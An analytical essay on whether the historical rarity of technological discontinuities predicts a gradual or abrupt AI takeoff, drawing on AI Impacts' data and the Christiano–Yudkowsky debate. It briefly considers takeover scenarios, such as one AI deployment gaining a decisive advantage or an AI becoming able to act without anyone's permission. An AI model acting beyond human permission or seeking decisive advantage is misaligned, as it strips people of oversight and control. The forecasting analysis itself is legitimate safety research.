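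Grace found a relatively sharp change in the rate of progress in 15 of the 38 trends. In 14 of those 15, at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. At most six of the other 23 trends had any discontinuity. If the relationship is real, a jump makes further fast progress much more likely. Grace called this a quick observation that needed checking before anyone relied on it.

Part of the association probably comes from AI Impacts' method, in which a lasting change of pace can count as a discontinuity. Not every change of pace counts as one, however. Progress in the land speed record went from 1.8 to 164 miles an hour per year around the arrival of jet-propelled cars, but the new records came so close together that none was ten years ahead of a linear trend through the whole history. Faster progress also does not always last. After Djoser, Egyptian builders raised the height record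 to 146.5 metres within about a century, and then nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years.

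## Using the record in arguments about AI takeoff

Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it, and it may be fast or slow, smooth or abrupt. The argument from the historical record is that large jumps are rare in technology and AI is a technology, so a large jump near human-level AI is unlikely unless something particular to AI makes jumps more likely.

The likelihood of such a jump affects which dangers deserve the most preparation. According to AI Impacts, a large jump makes it easier for one group to gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, or for a single deployment of an AI system to matter more than all the others. Both outcomes arguably require one.

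### The base rate for AI

When AI Impacts first made this argument, it had verified only about five jumps of more than ten years, and it called the base rate for large jumps extremely low. The finished project weakened this first step of the argument. Grace wrote in 2020 that jumps were more common than she had thought, "though still not that common".

The base rate also depends on the question. A given trend had about a 0.1 percent chance of a large robust discontinuity in a given year. But the takeoff debate is mostly about whether AI will pass one particular level of ability in a jump. The closest historical figure for that is the share of progress that came from large robust discontinuities. That share was 14 percent, which is not negligible even if the choice of trends inflated it.

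Nuño Sempere used his own sample of technologies to estimate a prior of about 10 percent that a technology would have a large robust discontinuity, then raised it to about 30 percent for AI. If AI does have one, he put the chance of it happening in any given year at about 2 percent. He said he had relied on his forecasting experience instead of a principled method, and that more thought might change the estimate substantially. The 30 percent covers a discontinuity at any point in the history of AI, so the chance of one close to human level should be smaller.

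He thought GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, might have been a discontinuity, and gave it as one possible reason for the increase. A commenter objected that OpenAI had simply spent more on a method whose results were already improving predictably. GPT-3 had about ten times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) as the largest previous language model, but charts of its prediction errors showed no obvious break.

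### Reasons AI might be special

AI Impacts reviewed eleven arguments that AI is more likely to jump than other technologies, and found none convincing. One is that intelligence may depend on a single simple algorithm, so researchers might discover it in one step and gain a lot of capability at once. AI Impacts replied that people have invented many simple things, and jumps have still been rare. A defender of the argument would have to show that intelligence is unusually simple even among inventions, and that simple inventions tend to cause jumps. Grace still listed the role of insights as an open question in 2020.

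Another argument is that AI could help build better AI, which would improve AI even faster. AI Impacts answered that such feedback loops are common but very rarely run fast and far enough to dominate the world, and it wanted a quantitative model showing why this one would be exceptional. It also acknowledged that the result would not strictly be a discontinuity, because each step would be only a little faster than the last. A low rate of past discontinuities is therefore limited evidence against an intelligence explosion.

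A third argument is that machines' skills are uneven. A machine can replace a person at a task only when it is good enough at every part, and by then it may be far better than the person at some parts. For example, by the time self-driving cars are safe enough for general use, they may be much better than human drivers at noticing bicycles. AI Impacts replied that the same thing should happen whenever one kind of process replaces another, yet large jumps are rare. People can also use a technology for part of a task before it replaces them, as drivers already do with computer navigation.

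AI Impacts said it would reconsider if it had missed a pattern of such jumps elsewhere. Two of the ten large robust events in its later results are good candidates. The aeroplane and the ballistic missile each broke the transatlantic speed record as soon as they had enough range. Both events fit the argument, so the reply is weaker than it was at first.

Gradual technical progress might also cross a threshold at which its value suddenly rises, as when a boat that improves a little each year becomes able to reach the next island. AI Impacts used the example of a gun that becomes a hundred times more useful once its bullets exceed 500 metres per second. Manufacturers would be willing to spend almost a hundred times as much to reach that speed, so bullet speed would jump, but value for money might not, because the first such gun would also be much more expensive. Nuclear weapons fit this account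 fairly well, since they jumped in power but not clearly in cost-effectiveness. This reasoning holds only if people can see the threshold coming and spend money to reach it early.

### What Christiano and Yudkowsky take from history

Paul Christiano, who co-founded AI Impacts, made an influential case for a gradual takeoff in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had long expected an abrupt one. In September 2021, he wrote a running commentary on the essay, and the two then debated it in an online chat.

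Christiano argues that a slightly worse version of something is usually easier to build, and that a slightly worse version of a very powerful AI would have almost as much impact. He therefore expects the world to change dramatically before the most powerful systems arrive. He predicts that world economic output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. He thinks history mostly supports the basic argument, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. He sees strong reasons to expect a jump in the case of nuclear weapons, and said that comparably strong reasons in the case of AI would largely persuade him of a fast takeoff, but he had not found any.

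Yudkowsky agrees that a powerful AI will have precursors, but doubts that they will matter much. In his view, 95 percent of a design need not provide even 10 percent of the impact. An hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, its builders had a pile of uranium and graphite that could almost sustain one. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their first successful aeroplane, but these were not aeroplanes that flew 80 percent slower. Nobody built a "preatomic bomb" with most of the technology of an atomic bomb and a tenth of its effect.

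He also compares AI self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction. In a pile of uranium, each splitting atom releases neutrons that may split others. The reaction dies out if each split causes slightly less than one more on average, and grows exponentially if it causes slightly more than one. An AI that improves itself might cross a similar threshold after a small change in its design.

Grace (2015) pointed out in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* that this analogy is separate from the historical jump in explosive power. Chemical explosives also depend on chain reactions. The jump came mainly from the much greater energy available in atomic nuclei, and Grace saw no obvious equivalent in AI. Scientists discovered fission less than seven years before the first nuclear explosion. Even if bombs had grown steadily stronger over those years, each year would have brought about a thousand years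 of progress at the old rate. The behaviour of a single pile can therefore explain very little of the jump. The record shows that a technology can begin far ahead of its predecessors, but this isn't evidence that AI self-improvement would suddenly run away.

Yudkowsky's other examples include AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's best players at the board game Go. Christiano attributes much of its lead to spending, because individual programmers had set the earlier standard before a large laboratory took up the problem. He expects big gains to be harder to find in areas where many people already invest, and he expects companies to invest trillions of dollars in AI before it can transform the world.

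Yudkowsky replied that a large field can still neglect the approach that turns out to matter. Total spending on military research was enormous before the atomic bomb, but little of it went to nuclear fission. The disagreement is partly about whether people will invest heavily in the particular approach that leads to the most powerful AI. The record cannot settle this, because Grace did not establish whether trends jump less when people put more effort into them.

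Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagree about human evolution, which is outside the record because it is not a technology. Yudkowsky thinks it shows that a fairly small change in design can produce many abilities at once, since only humans build spaceships even though chimpanzees have similar brains. Christiano answers that evolution was not selecting for science or engineering, whereas AI developers will deliberately pursue useful abilities. Yudkowsky grants that this could change the path of progress, but he keeps his conclusion.

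Scott Alexander (2022), in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, called this kind of exchange "reference class tennis", in which each side answers one precedent with another and there are enough precedents to support either conclusion. The AI Impacts record improves on this by counting jumps across a sizeable collection of trends. But someone who thinks AI resembles the evolution of humans more than the development of ships can still reject the whole collection. Christiano himself was far from certain, and according to Alexander he gave a fast takeoff about a one in three chance.

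### Metrics chosen in hindsight

Yudkowsky remarked that some part of any process will look continuous. This weakens arguments from smooth trends, because an analyst who chooses the metric and the period afterwards can make almost any history look gradual. Alexander imagined an AI whose IQ triples every year. Its makers publish a paper in a minor journal the year it goes from 5 to 15, and it transforms society the year it goes from 66 to 200. The rate of progress never changes, but people learn which metric to track too late for it to be useful.

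A commenter on Sempere's work asked whether progress in large ships looked continuous to Tokugawa Japan or the Aztecs. A few specialists may see steady improvement in a technology that comes as a shock to everyone else.

The best reply to the charge that metrics were chosen afterwards to hide jumps is to use only metrics that people were already trying to improve. AI Impacts limited its claim that discontinuities are rare to natural and desirable metrics of this kind. It excluded metrics such as the number of eight-foot marshmallow unicorns, which might rise sharply if one rich person took an interest. The researchers also favored metrics that seemed likely to jump, which should have made history look more abrupt.

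This reply is less helpful for new abilities, which nobody could have measured before they existed. AI Impacts argued that an important new ability would also cause a jump in some broader metric, such as the ability to turn resources into profit. That seems reasonable if people can quickly put the ability to use. Yudkowsky expects regulation and slow adoption to prevent such a jump, so he thinks world output could stay on trend until an AI became powerful enough to act without anyone's permission.

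### Korzekwa's patterns

Rick Korzekwa of AI Impacts tried another way of learning from history in 2022. He looked for regularities in how major new capabilities arrive, and described four:

- The first version is almost always terrible.
- Progress often speeds up afterwards.
- Rapid or accelerating progress usually comes beforehand.
- The scientists working in the field are usually uncertain about what will succeed.

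The first laser, for example, had little practical use, but later lasers were vastly more intense than other artificial lights. Korzekwa had not checked the patterns rigorously, and he thought AI was unlikely to follow them exactly. If it did, the first version of an important AI capability would be weak, but people might have little time before much better versions followed.

Nuclear weapons were his clearest exception to the first pattern. He suggested that wartime urgency, secrecy and scarce materials pushed the Manhattan Project to solve many practical problems before testing anything. Without these pressures, its scientists would probably have built a test device that was useless as a weapon. By contrast, researchers could build and improve lasers cheaply, so the first one did not need to be useful.

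A critic answered that Little Boy, the bomb dropped on Hiroshima, was already the crude first version. It was heavy and inefficient but still far more powerful than any conventional bomb. He also thought the patterns were impossible to refute, since one can always find a metric and period in which progress looks smooth. He argued that physics would have been a better guide than history, because measurements of atomic masses could have shown how much energy fission would release. Korzekwa replied that he was describing what usually happens, not proposing a law, and that the nuclear exception should make people more worried about AI.

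Another reader pointed out that many of the examples came from the search for discontinuities, while AI might develop more like computers or guns. Korzekwa basically agreed, so his patterns are better treated as hypotheses about inventions with a clear first version than as a forecast for AI.

### Abrupt jumps and fast growth

Progress can be extremely fast without a discontinuity. Christiano's "slow" takeoff, for example, would still be faster than any economic growth in history.

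World output currently doubles about every 25 years. If it suddenly doubled in one year, that would be 25 years of progress at the old rate, or a discontinuity of 24 years after subtracting the year that passed. Now suppose output first doubled over four years. Each of those years would contain 6.25 years of progress at the old rate, and a lead of 5.25 years is too small to count. If a researcher then adopted the faster growth as the new trend, a later doubling in one year would be only three years ahead of it. With yearly data, the fast takeoff therefore counts as a moderate discontinuity, while the slow one contains no discontinuity.

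A smooth acceleration could still leave people very little time. In the debate, Christiano described AI progress whose doubling time falls from twelve months to six and then to three. If this pattern continued indefinitely, the doubling times would add up to only 24 months, at which point growth would become infinite. Real growth would reach some limit first, as the size of the Royal Navy's ships presumably did. Even so, the transformation could be very rapid without any single step departing from the trend. The rarity of discontinuities is therefore much weaker evidence against an acceleration like this than against sudden leaps.

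### Measuring jumps in AI

AI Impacts measured two AI trends and found no discontinuity of ten years or more in either. The first was the rating of the best chess programs from 1984 to 2018, which rose so steadily that a jump to four years ahead of the trend in 2008 stands out. The second was performance in the ImageNet contest, in which programs label photographs. AlexNet, the neural network that won in 2012, was an important advance, but it was only a few years ahead of the earlier trend, which was very short. Grace cautioned that two trends are not many. AI Impacts did not measure progress in Go, but Christiano guessed that a jump like AlphaGo's was equivalent to a few years of progress.

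More recent AI trends are so steep that the ten-year threshold is very hard to reach. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests of AI into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In *The Epoch Brief* of November 11, 2026, it reported that Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174, beating the 169 scored by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. An Epoch AI data insight from September 2026 found that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, the gain equaled about four months of progress, even before subtracting the time since the previous record. A ten-year discontinuity would require a gain of at least 140 points.

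The threshold is even more demanding for the length of tasks that AI can complete. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person, and finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months on its largely software tasks, and that public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set. Ten years of progress at that rate is

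120 months / 3.6 months per doubling ≈ 33 doublings

which multiplies the length by about ten billion. A model would have to go from tasks of 27 hours to tasks of about 33 million years to be ten years ahead of the trend.

A 2,400-fold increase, like the one from nuclear weapons, would take AI from 27-hour tasks to tasks of about 65,000 hours, or more than 30 years of full-time work. But that is only about 11 doublings, or 3.4 years of progress, so it would not count as even a moderate discontinuity.

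A commenter on Sempere's work found much the same problem with spending. If a government had secretly spent a trillion dollars on an AI project when the largest known projects cost about $100 million, the secret project's budget would have been ten thousand times as large. Given how fast the computing power used to train AI was then growing, this would have put the project slightly under four years ahead.

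The absence of ten-year jumps in AI is therefore weak evidence that its progress will not be abrupt in ways that matter. Researchers could use a lower threshold for steep trends, such as one year or a certain number of doublings. To get a historical rate for comparison, they would have to count the smaller jumps in other technologies, because AI Impacts' rates include only jumps of at least ten years. Grace left the distribution of these smaller jumps for future work.
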